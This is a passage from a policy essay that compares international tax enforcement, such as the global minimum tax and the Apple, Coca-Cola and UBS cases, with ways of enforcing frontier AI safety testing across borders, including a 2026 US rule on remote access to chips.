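B has less reason to cooperate on AI safety than on tax, because it gains 8 from collecting a top-up tax but has to pay testers to test a model. If B does test models, it could charge fees, and having its own regulator could keep A's inspectors out of its data centres. It could also attract developers by offering one quick set of tests that every other country accepts. These benefits are probably small, so A and C should expect to do more of the work themselves than tax authorities do.

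### When there is no common rate

Tax authorities can compare a 5 per cent tax rate with a 15 per cent one, but safety rules have no single number to compare. Suppose country A requires ten tests before a model's release, while country B requires none but makes developers pay for any harm their models cause. Country B's rule might make a cautious developer test more than country A's would, but do nothing to restrain a reckless one that couldn't pay for a disaster.

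Existing laws differ in this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that nearly all of the twenty cover the same four functions in similar terms, but through such different structures that the study describes them as "not a ranking from weak to strong". Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, along with a numerical threshold. A quarter of the rules govern a single sector, such as finance or the courts. Scores out of 100 for these systems would mostly reflect the scorer's own preferences.

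The tax rate is also less objective than it looks. Governments had to agree which taxes count, how to adjust profits, and whether a grant is income or a tax cut. In the side-by-side deal, they even accepted a differently designed system as adequate, based on a list of conditions that critics suspect were chosen to fit the United States. But governments could still compare rates, and an American minimum of 12.6 per cent is clearly below the global minimum of 15 per cent.

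Regulators can avoid this problem by comparing the evidence about each model rather than the laws of each country. Instead of judging whether B's legal system is better or worse than its own, A's regulator has to decide whether somebody has competently tested the model's ability to help make a pathogen, and whether the regulator has the results. If so, it doesn't matter whether the company did the test because of a statute, an insurer or a fear of lawsuits.

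This would require mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's evaluations. Other industries already do this. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has testing bodies review each other's work and stops countries from demanding duplicate tests. China accepts foreign flight crew licences issued under requirements that meet ICAO's minimum standards.

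A model is harder to certify than a household appliance because its developer can keep changing it after the test. A should therefore accept an evaluation only for the version and setup that were tested. It should also require testers to be independent, to have enough time and access to try to draw out the model's full abilities, and to hand over their detailed results as well as a certificate. Because there are few frontier models, A could repeat at least one test on each. If A's result were much worse than B's, A could stop accepting the original tester's work until somebody explained the difference.

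Some duties can't be topped up. A can make a company run a missing test, file a missing report or fix poor security, but it can't give engineers in B a court that will protect them if they report a violation. It can require the parent to promise not to retaliate and penalise it for breaking that promise, which is worth doing but gives those engineers less protection than they would have in A.

### Sovereignty, poorer countries and great powers

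B may object that its AI rules are its own business, and critics of the minimum tax make a similar complaint. If Vietnam gives a German company a tax holiday to attract a factory, and has no top-up tax of its own, Germany may collect much of the tax Vietnam gave up. Vietnam then loses the revenue and gains little advantage.

The OECD replies that developing countries can collect the top-up first by passing a domestic tax. This protects their revenue, though not their freedom to offer a lower rate. A top-up safety duty would limit B's freedom in the same way, but it is easier to justify. B's tax holiday costs other countries money, whereas an untested model from B could injure people in A and C who had no say in B's laws. B would still decide how to regulate AI that stays small or serves only its own people. The objection is stronger if A adds demands largely unrelated to safety, so the agreed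 minimum should be short and concern serious harm.

Fairness to poorer countries is a harder problem. They may lack the money for a regulator, and if they cannot afford to meet the standard, a ban on chip exports could shut them out of AI altogether. Rich countries can also return a minimum tax to companies through grants more easily than poor ones can. A high threshold would help, since it would exempt nearly everything developers in a poor country are likely to build.

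Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed organisation could also inspect companies for governments that asked it to, and those governments would impose any penalties. Aviation provides a precedent for practical help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. Poorer countries should also help write the standards, although the countries with the leading developers will demand more influence. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and a similar AI body might have to reserve seats for those most advanced in AI.

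The most serious objection is that the United States or China would exempt itself. The side-by-side deal makes this plausible, and an exemption would do more damage than in tax. Many large multinationals have parents outside the United States, so the minimum tax still raises money without the American ones. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement that exempted both countries would cover almost none of them. Trager and colleagues also note that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over aviation or over nuclear power, where they agreed on preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

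The tax deal suggests a way to limit the damage. The United States won its companies an exemption from the rules that other countries apply to a group's worldwide profits, but the companies are still subject to domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they operate. Country C should likewise write its testing duty so that it doesn't depend on any agreement with A. A's developers would then have to pass C's tests before selling in C, even if A won an exemption for their work elsewhere. C should also refuse to accept A's rules as equivalent merely because A is powerful. It could publish its conditions for equivalence before anyone applied, require evidence from actual models, and make every recognition expire after two years. A review in 2029 may be soon enough for a tax, but developers could have released several more generations of models by then.

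## Audits, delay and penalties

Country C can write a testing duty that doesn't depend on any other country, but the duty protects nobody if C's regulator takes ten years to enforce it. Tax authorities often take that long, even in cases they win.

### Apple's Irish profits

Two Apple subsidiaries were incorporated in Ireland but not resident there for tax. In 1991 and 2007 the Irish tax authority approved a method for calculating the profits of their Irish branches. The method excluded profits from Apple's intellectual property, essentially because the subsidiaries had head offices outside Ireland. The European Commission found that those head offices had no employees or premises. Mobile World Live reported that by 2014 the arrangement had cut Apple's tax rate to as little as 0.005 per cent, or €50 per €1 million of profit.

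The Commission opened a formal investigation in June 2014. In August 2016 it decided that Ireland had given Apple unlawful state aid, a kind of subsidy that EU law forbids, and ordered Ireland to recover the money. Ireland didn't want the money, and both it and Apple appealed. A lower EU court sided with them in 2020. On 10 September 2024 the EU's highest court overturned that ruling and gave final judgment for the Commission (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2024). Apple said the case had only ever been about "which government we are required to pay".

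While the case was in court, the money was in an escrow fund that Ireland and Apple oversaw together. *Winding up of the Ireland Apple escrow fund*, a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, the state auditor, records that Apple paid in €13.1 billion of tax and €1.2 billion of interest in 2018. Apple later took out €455 million because it owed tax on some of the same profits in other countries. By May 2025 Ireland had received the rest, about €14.2 billion after investment gains and costs. Ireland's legal fees were about €10.3 million.

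So the delay cost Ireland very little. The final figure understates how well Apple did, because the recovery order went back only to 2003 and Apple kept whatever it had saved in the twelve years before that. Apple also paid no fine, since a state aid case only recovers the subsidy. Country A should expect B to do as Ireland did and spend years in court defending a developer that has invested in B.

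### Coca-Cola's foreign affiliates

Transfer pricing means setting prices for transactions between companies in the same group, such as a trademark license from a parent to its subsidiary. These prices determine how much profit each country can tax, which is why the arm's length principle applies to them.

Coca-Cola licenses foreign affiliates to make the concentrate for its drinks. In 1996 it settled a dispute with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, over its taxes for 1987 to 1995. Under the formula they agreed, each affiliate kept a profit equal to 10 per cent of its sales and split the rest equally with the parent. An affiliate with sales of 100 and a profit of 60 would keep 35 and owe the parent 25.

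Coca-Cola said in its filing for the quarter to 3 July 2026 that the IRS had then checked and accepted this formula in five rounds of audits, up to 2006. In September 2015 the IRS rejected it for 2007 to 2009. It instead compared the affiliates with independent bottlers, which earn much less, and moved more than $9 billion of income to the American parent. Coca-Cola challenged this in the Tax Court that December. The trial took place in 2018, the court mostly sided with the IRS in 2020, and in August 2024 it set the additional tax at $2.7 billion.

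With interest, the bill came to $6.0 billion. Coca-Cola appealed and paid the bill in September 2024, which stopped the interest. The appeal court heard the case on 25 June 2026, more than sixteen years after the last disputed year ended, and the dispute is still open. The company estimates it could owe about $14 billion more if it loses and the IRS applies the same method to 2010 through 2025. It has set aside only $529 million, because it expects to win.

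At the hearing, Coca-Cola's lawyer argued that the IRS should have given notice before it changed methods. The lawyer also argued that the IRS had been inconsistent, because it still used the old formula for 11 of the 18 affiliates. The government replied that each tax year is considered separately and that the 1996 agreement promised only relief from penalties. Judges pressed both sides, according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up*.

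An AI regulator could easily end up in the same argument. If the regulator accepts a developer's testing method for three models and rejects it for the fourth, the developer will say it relied on the earlier approvals. Each approval should therefore cover one model and expire on a stated date.

Coca-Cola's case is not an isolated one. In September 2026, Meta was still fighting a tax bill of nearly $16 billion for 2017 to 2019, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*.

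### Paying before arguing

Britain introduced its diverted profits tax in 2015 to discourage such delays. The rate was 25 per cent when ordinary corporation tax was 20 per cent, and rose to 31 per cent in 2023 when corporation tax rose to 25 per cent. A company must tell the tax authority, HMRC, if the tax might apply to its arrangements. BDO's *HMRC publishes transfer pricing, DPT statistics for 2023-24* explains that HMRC can also start the process itself with a preliminary notice. Once HMRC issues the final charge, the company has 30 days to pay and can't postpone payment by appealing.

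A review period follows, in which the company can correct its ordinary tax return. Suppose it diverted £100 million of profit and has paid £31 million in tax on it. If it concedes that the profit belonged in Britain, it owes £25 million in corporation tax instead. If it doesn't, it has to win an appeal to get the £31 million back. The company gains nothing by dragging out the review, because HMRC already has the money.

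Investigations under the UK's diverted profits tax brought in £1.8 billion in 2024–25, up from £117 million the year before. HMRC had around 53 reviews open in March 2025, involving £3.5 billion, according to TaxProf Blog's *UK Yields Record £3.4 Billion From Transfer Pricing Cases* (2026). EY's *UK HMRC publishes annual transfer pricing and diverted profits tax statistics* (2026) reports that most of the £1.8 billion came from companies paying more corporation tax, not from the 31 per cent charge. We would expect this if the threat of the higher rate makes companies settle.

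It doesn't prove that the threat works, though. KPMG's *HMRC transfer pricing yield hits an all time high* cautions that the yield swings from year to year with the number and outcome of the cases HMRC resolves. A few large settlements could explain most of the jump, and nobody knows what those companies would have paid without the tax.

Britain has replaced the tax with a charge within corporation tax on "unassessed transfer pricing profits", for accounting periods that begin on or after 1 January 2026. The rate is still 31 per cent, but companies can now use tax treaties to avoid paying twice on the same profit.

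Under an AI version of this rule, a developer that thinks A's duty doesn't apply to its model would run the tests, hold the release until A had seen the results, and then appeal. This is harsher than the tax rule because HMRC can refund £31 million with interest, but A can't restore a developer's lost two-month lead over its competitors.

### Undeclared accounts and the risk of getting caught

The United States changed the behaviour of people with secret foreign accounts mainly by convincing them that they would be caught. In 2008 it went to court for the names of American clients of the Swiss bank UBS. The bank paid $780 million in 2009 and later agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts. Americans who wilfully hid an account already faced a penalty of up to half its balance for each year they hid it. The IRS now offered those who came forward a penalty of 20 per cent of the highest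 balance, and usually no prosecution.

Taxpayers with an undeclared account of $1 million faced a penalty of $200,000 if they disclosed it, or as much as $500,000 a year if they were caught. When the IRS announced the end of its disclosure programmes in 2018, it said that more than 56,000 taxpayers had used them and paid $11.1 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties.

*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the early enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion. Most of them began reporting the accounts without using the official programme, hoping that nobody would ask about earlier years. The maximum penalty had been in law since 2004, but it frightened few people until the authorities obtained some account holders' names.

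Tax authorities also need staff to check the names they collect. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) finds that an extra dollar spent on auditing Americans in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with about $5 for those in the bottom half. Much of the money arrives later, because people report more income after being audited. The study covered individuals, and audits may have less effect on a multinational with a large legal department. But governments often leave this money uncollected. The IRS lost nearly a third of its revenue agents, who examine the more complicated returns, in the first months of 2025, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration.

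### How large a penalty has to be

A company moves when S > R + M + pF, where S is what it saves, R the cost of moving, M the lost revenue, p the chance of getting caught and F the penalty. To keep the company at home, the penalty has to satisfy:

F > (S − R − M) ÷ p

In the invented example used throughout, the company's gain before any penalty, S − R − M, is $50 million, or $90 million if it already owns a data centre in B. These are the smallest penalties that would cancel those gains:

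| Chance of getting caught | Company that has to build in B | Company with a data centre in B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $180 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $900 million |
| 2% | $2.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | $9 billion |

A penalty must be larger to have the same effect if it is paid later. For a company that discounts future payments at 8 per cent a year, a $500 million penalty paid in ten years without interest is equivalent to one of $232 million paid today. The delayed penalty would have to be about $1.1 billion to match $500 million paid immediately.

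A regulator should prefer raising the chance of detection to raising the penalty. In theory, doubling either one deters equally well, but courts hesitate to impose enormous penalties, and a company can't pay more than it has.

The formula is also based only on the company's gain. If its untested model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, twenty times the company's gain of $50 million. A penalty that just outweighs that gain would keep this company at home, but not a rival that gained twice as much. No developer could pay for $1 trillion of damage. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in 1984 that safety rules applied in advance work better than liability afterwards when those responsible could not pay for the harm.

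### Why interest doesn't help

Coca-Cola's tax bill grew with interest from $2.7 billion to $6.0 billion, or roughly 5 per cent a year. If the appeal court upholds the bill, the American government will have been paid late but compensated for the delay. Ireland was also paid late with compensation, except for the years before 2003.

A safety regulator that wins after ten years gets much less than a tax authority would. If somebody used the model to start an epidemic in the second year, interest on the fine doesn't undo the deaths. Even a modest harm, such as the theft of weights that a company stored carelessly in B, may be permanent. Most unsafe models will probably never cause a catastrophe, and many of their faults can be repaired. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which cases can be repaired, so a regulator can't wait to find out.

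It follows that an AI regulator needs some powers that a tax authority can do without. Each has a real cost.

### Clearance in advance

The rules could require a developer to get the regulator's clearance before it trains a model, before it relies on the model internally or sells it, or at both points. Before training, there is no model to test and dangerous abilities have not yet appeared, so the regulator can examine only the developer's security, its testing plans and its reasons for thinking the run is safe.

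*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts AI with medicine, where American drug companies must give the regulator detailed trial plans and results before and during testing. A company can begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the regulator objects. This default prevents an understaffed regulator from stopping all research by failing to respond. But it also lets bad plans through when the regulator is too busy to review them, so it suits AI training better than the release of a model that has failed a test.

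An invented example illustrates the cost. Developers submit 20 models a year, one of them dangerous. Each review takes a month, and a month's delay costs a developer $50 million, as in the earlier example. The regulator catches nine in ten dangerous models but also wrongly holds one in ten safe ones for another two months each.

- The routine wait costs 20 × $50 million = $1 billion a year.
- False alarms hold 1.9 safe models a year, at $100 million each, for $190 million.
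- The regulator stops 0.9 dangerous models a year, so each one costs about $1.3 billion to stop.

About two-thirds of the models held for review would be safe, which would make the regulator unpopular, but the review could still be worthwhile. By one estimate, an accidental fault in a single update from the security company CrowdStrike cost large American companies $5.4 billion in 2024. The review would also cost much less if the regulator worked alongside the developer's own final tests, because there would be no routine wait. The remaining cost would come from false alarms, at about $210 million for each dangerous model stopped.

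Releasing a model in stages further reduces the burden of delay, because the regulator can let a few vetted customers use the model while finishing its checks. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (Sun, 2026) reports that the European Commission supported a staged release for Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, after the model's disclosure in April 2026.

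Requiring clearance before training imposes a different cost, because it delays the developer. A $2.5 billion cluster that loses its value over five years loses about $42 million a month, even when idle. The developer can use the chips to serve customers while it waits, but it will still resent the delay and may look for a country without one. Clearance therefore has to apply to the parent company and to sales in C, wherever the chips are. Otherwise it increases S and drives away the companies it was meant to check.

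### Inspectors and foreign records

A developer can change a model after clearance, so inspectors need continuing access to logs, staff and the model itself. For the A-B-C company, inspectors could get most of this access from the parent's offices in A, provided the parent can see everything the subsidiary does in B.

The main drawback is that inspectors could leak developers' secrets. An inspector who visits three developers learns the methods of all three, and one of them is likely to offer the inspector a job. A waiting period before inspectors can join a developer would help, but it would also deter good applicants. Inspectors who spend years at the same developer may also start to see things its way, so A should rotate them.

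Records held in B need a separate rule because the subsidiary may delete them before A asks for them. A could require the parent to keep test results, training logs and copies of the model from set points in training, with a second copy of the test results in A. Storage is cheap, and fifty copies of a 1.4-terabyte model take up 70 terabytes, less than the four engineers carried to Malaysia in their suitcases. But any stored copy could be stolen, and an unfinished model may lack the safeguards of the final one. The developer should therefore keep the weights encrypted in one secure place and send A only a digital fingerprint of them, so that A could detect any later change.

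If B forbids the subsidiary to hand over the records, A could borrow a rule from American tax law. When a company fails to produce foreign documents after a formal request, a court can stop it from using those documents later in its own defence. A could likewise refuse to consider any evidence of safety that the company had withheld, and treat a missing test as a failed one. This would penalise a company that honestly cannot obey both countries' laws, so A should warn companies of the rule before they send a model to B.

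### Suspending a service

When a danger appears after release, the regulator needs to be able to stop the service within hours or days. Italy has tried both a suspension and a fine under data protection law. At the end of March 2023, its regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later, with changes. The regulator did not impose the €15 million fine until December 2024, and in March 2026 a court annulled it on jurisdictional grounds without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, as Sun reports.

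Suspension hurts people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital may depend on the model, and a business whose product is built on it may not survive a month's suspension. The regulator should start with smaller steps where they are enough, such as switching off one tool, refusing new accounts or moving customers back to the previous version. A judge should review any full suspension within days, and the suspension should lapse unless the regulator renews it. Some suspensions will still be mistakes, and an official who fears being blamed for them may wait too long to act on a real danger.

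Suspending sales in C also does not affect downloaded copies or the group's own use in B. To stop the internal use, A has to issue an order to the parent.

### Fines and powers in force

The EU has the strongest powers of the three Western jurisdictions. It can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider for refusing access to the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

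California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law provides for resident inspectors or lets a regulator recall a model.

Suppose the A-B-C company has a turnover of $30 billion. The EU's maximum fine would be $900 million, enough to cancel the $50 million gain from moving if the chance of getting caught is above about 6 per cent. A single $1 million penalty wouldn't cancel that gain even if detection were certain, and California would have to prove at least 50 violations to do so. The state penalties won't keep a company that has decided to leave purely on financial grounds, but they may still work through embarrassment, since a developer that has to sell to banks and governments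 won't want a court to find that it lied about safety.

Enforcement of these frontier rules has barely begun. Sun concluded in July 2026 that binding rules on frontier models were arriving faster than the enforcement behind them. This is unsurprising, because the EU's fining powers were still a few weeks away and New York's law was months away. Regulators had mostly used older laws. After people used X's chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes in January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, decided that xAI, the chatbot's developer, was outside its jurisdiction because Grok was not a service on which users share content with each other. A regulator can spend months on a question like that before it examines any documents.

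### A handful of developers

AI regulators have a large advantage over tax authorities because they have far fewer companies to watch. HMRC has to choose which of thousands of multinationals to examine, but a country with six frontier developers and 60 specialists could permanently assign ten to each. A frontier cluster is also hard to hide because it is a huge building with a visible electricity supply, whereas a company can shift a patent's profits with one contract. So p could be close to 1 for a large training run, in which case even a modest penalty would deter violations.

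It's much lower for evaluations and internal use, which inspectors would have to discover from logs and people.

Delay is the bigger problem. Coca-Cola took its case to the Tax Court in December 2015, the month OpenAI was founded. By the time the court reached its final figure in 2024, OpenAI had released GPT-4. A regulator that takes even a year to decide a case may be ruling on a model that the developer has already replaced and used to help build its successor.

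A may also be unable to fill the 60 specialist posts. People who can judge a frontier model's abilities can usually earn far more at a developer, and a government that trains them may lose them within a year or two. A could pay above its normal salary scales, charge developers a fee to cover the cost, and share testers with C. If it still can't fill the posts, it should assign the specialists it has to clearance and leave the penalty cases to lawyers, who are easier to hire and can take longer over their work.

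## The American rule on renting advanced chips abroad

On 19 November 2026 the United States put into force a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around its chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. The rule restricts access by companies from named countries and sets no safety standard for models. It treats a Chinese developer that tests its models thoroughly the same as one that tests nothing, and it doesn't stop an American developer from training an untested model in Malaysia. Safety regulators can still learn from it, because it is an anti-circumvention rule that a government already applies to computing power outside its borders.

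### Why renting escaped the earlier controls

The earlier controls applied to shipments of chips. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud. It repeated that advice in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. ByteDance could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy.

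BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, confirmed that sales of chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence, because the requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Sellers had begun to doubt this after a Biden-era rule folded the requirement into a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration then declined to enforce. The guidance also let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice", but it did not address renting.

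In January 2026, the administration agreed to consider licences for selling China slightly older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, with some conditions on remote use. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer had to vet its customers to prevent banned organisations from using the chips remotely. The seller also had to give BIS a list of intended remote users in countries including Belarus, China and Cuba, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The policy also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States.

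*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, casts doubt on whether such conditions can work, because nobody can feasibly control who uses the chips or for what. In any case, the conditions applied only to sales to China and Macau, so they did not cover a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to ByteDance.

### Whose computing, and how much

The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some overseas data centres. It applies when the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications case by case,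 so the rule isn't a complete ban.

Under the ultimate-parent test, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese when it rents chips, as it already did when it bought them. The test doesn't affect the A-B-C company unless country A is on the list. The rule covers chips supplied to data centres outside the United States, wherever the chips were made, so it doesn't appear to stop a Chinese company from renting a cluster in Texas.

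A volume of chips is significant if its combined total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The newer B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion, so its TPP is about 36,000. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s or 330 B200s.

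The threshold is small by the standards of frontier AI. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance arranged to use in Malaysia total about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold. Four Chinese engineers used 300 servers there in 2025, which would have totaled about three times the threshold if each server held eight H200s.

Companies can rent just below the rule's threshold, but this wouldn't help them much with frontier training. If each B200 performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 330 of them would take more than nine years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. Companies could still use that many chips to fine-tune an existing model, test one for dangerous abilities, or serve a modest number of customers.

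A developer could try to stay under the threshold by renting 300 chips from each of 30 data centres. To counter this, the rule counts the chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If one operator runs two such sites with 250 B200s each for Chinese customers, the total of 500 is over the threshold.

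The clause should work well against a training run split between one operator's sites, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, which requires fast links between the sites. It works less well for inference and testing, where each site can handle requests independently. It also counts what data centres supply rather than the total a customer receives. If the 30 sites have different owners, each owner may be unaware that the customer is using the other 29.

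### What suppliers have to know

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" of how somebody will use the chips. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that a particular use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier can't avoid the requirement by refusing to ask who the customer is, but BIS still has to prove what the supplier knew or chose to ignore.

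Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories therefore have to investigate their customers, including whether anyone from the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that all data centres in Singapore will have to audit their clients' ownership to make sure they aren't shell companies or subsidiaries of Chinese parents. This will be difficult when the owners want to hide, as tax authorities find with the passive companies in foreign banks' reports.

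A company can also change its nationality openly. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer that really moved its headquarters to Singapore would seem to escape it, even if all its shareholders were Chinese. The ownership check would at least reveal those shareholders. American companies used inversions to exploit the same weakness in tax law.

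Suppliers can't avoid the rule by building the chips into another product. Exporters can often ignore American components that make up a small share of a foreign-made product, but Morrison Foerster notes that this allowance doesn't apply here. For example, a Malaysian manufacturer that builds B200s into its own servers still counts as a supplier of B200s.

### Chips already in place

The rule requires a new licence if a data centre starts providing more than the threshold to a listed country's companies after the original export. Without this requirement, a data centre in Malaysia could buy chips for local customers and lease them to ByteDance a month later. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original sale. The chips don't have to move for it to apply, because American export law already counts a change in an item's use or user within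 a foreign country as a transfer.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This spares them from having to break their contracts immediately. But in 90 days, a working cluster of 36,000 B200s could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly three times California's threshold.

The threat also concerns future supplies, because BIS can refuse a data centre its next generation of chips but can't switch off the ones already installed. An operator that expects to buy again has good reason to comply, much more than one that plans to use its existing chips until they wear out and then close.

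### Exemptions and listed countries

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example of who could benefit. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also trains language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. Since a company that rents out chips usually can't tell what a customer is running, BIS may have to rely on ByteDance's description of the work. An AI safety exemption for scientific research would have the same problem.

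The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The licence requirement lets officials ask questions before the chips arrive, without having to show that the supplier knew about a Chinese user. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

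The limit on serving Chinese companies applies to overseas data centres in every country, so moving one to an unlisted country doesn't avoid it. But the move may avoid the automatic licence check. A smuggler who used to route chips through Malaysia therefore has a reason to look for an unlisted country, and BIS has to notice the new route before it can list that country.

Companies with an American ultimate parent don't need a licence for the five countries, but BIS requires reports from them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If country A were the United States and country B were Malaysia, the A-B-C company's subsidiary would also be exempt. It would have an advantage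 over Malaysian competitors in getting chips, regardless of how it used them, although the monthly reports could show American officials how many it was acquiring.

BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. It may blacklist foreign companies or people involved in evasion, or temporarily ban exports to them. The threat to countries gives their governments a reason to investigate companies that have broken no local law. But governments might respond with token investigations, much as tax havens responded to the G20's threat in 2009 by signing treaties with each other.

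### The tax counterparts

| Clause | Closest tax counterpart | Trouble that tax experience predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate-parent test | Controlled foreign company rules | Disguised ownership; a new parent in another country |
| Threshold of 12,000,000 TPP | Revenue threshold for the global minimum tax | Activity just below the threshold |
| Linked data centres | Adding up American shareholders' stakes | Work split between unconnected owners |
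| Change of use after export | Canada's limit on old losses after a company changes control and business | Changes that nobody reports |
| Knowledge standard | Purpose tests | Long disputes about what a company had in mind |
| Customer due diligence | FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard | Disguised ownership; careless checks |
| 90-day deadline | Offshore disclosure programmes | Operators that stay quiet and hope |
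| Recommender exemption | Exemption for active income | An exemption that widens as companies relabel their work |
| Five listed countries | Tax haven blacklists | Movement to unlisted countries |
| Exemption for American groups | The side-by-side deal on the minimum tax | An exemption that widens as other countries ask for one |
| Consequences for tolerating evasion | The G20's 2009 threat of sanctions | Promises without enforcement |

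Companies have already designed chips to fit within earlier export controls. *The H20 Problem*, by the American think tank IFP, describes how Nvidia sold Chinese companies the H800, a slightly modified H100, for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts more than a million chips that companies designed to stay just within the limits and legally shipped to China. These cases suggest that BIS will have to revise any fixed threshold repeatedly.

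According to IFP, Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips. SemiAnalysis reports that traders re-exported restricted Nvidia chips to China from countries without restrictions. Somebody could in principle have tracked these physical goods, but renting chips leaves even less to track.

Disguised ownership is probably the most serious of these problems for the November rule. Splitting a frontier training run into clusters of 330 chips is inconvenient, and Commerce can add countries to its list. But a single convincing shell company could defeat the ultimate-parent test, the threshold and the due diligence.

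### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. In earlier opinions, BIS said its rules did not cover cloud computing. The November rule mostly avoids contradicting those opinions because it regulates the supply of chips to a data centre rather than the cloud service itself. The Wiley alert concludes that the rule narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

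That reasoning is strongest for new shipments, where BIS can attach conditions to a sale. It seems weaker for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago and relied on the old opinions when it rented them out. Morrison Foerster write that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS tried to punish an operator for those deployments, the operator would have a good argument that the agency had told everyone such deployments were allowed. Coca-Cola is making a similar complaint about the IRS's change of method.

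Congress could settle much of the question. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. He argued that Chinese companies could use American technology through the cloud because "physical export controls" didn't cover remote access. The House has passed the bill, according to Newsday, but it isn't yet law. Until it is enacted, the bill may help the rule's critics, who can ask why Congress would need to grant a power that BIS already had. A supporter could reply that Congress often writes existing powers into statute to remove doubt.

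The government also issued the rule in an unusual way, as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment. A court threw out the Treasury's 2019 regulation against schemes like Liberty Global's because the Treasury had skipped the same steps. The chip rule should be safer from such a challenge, because the 2018 statute exempts export controls from most of those procedures. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can still change the rule.

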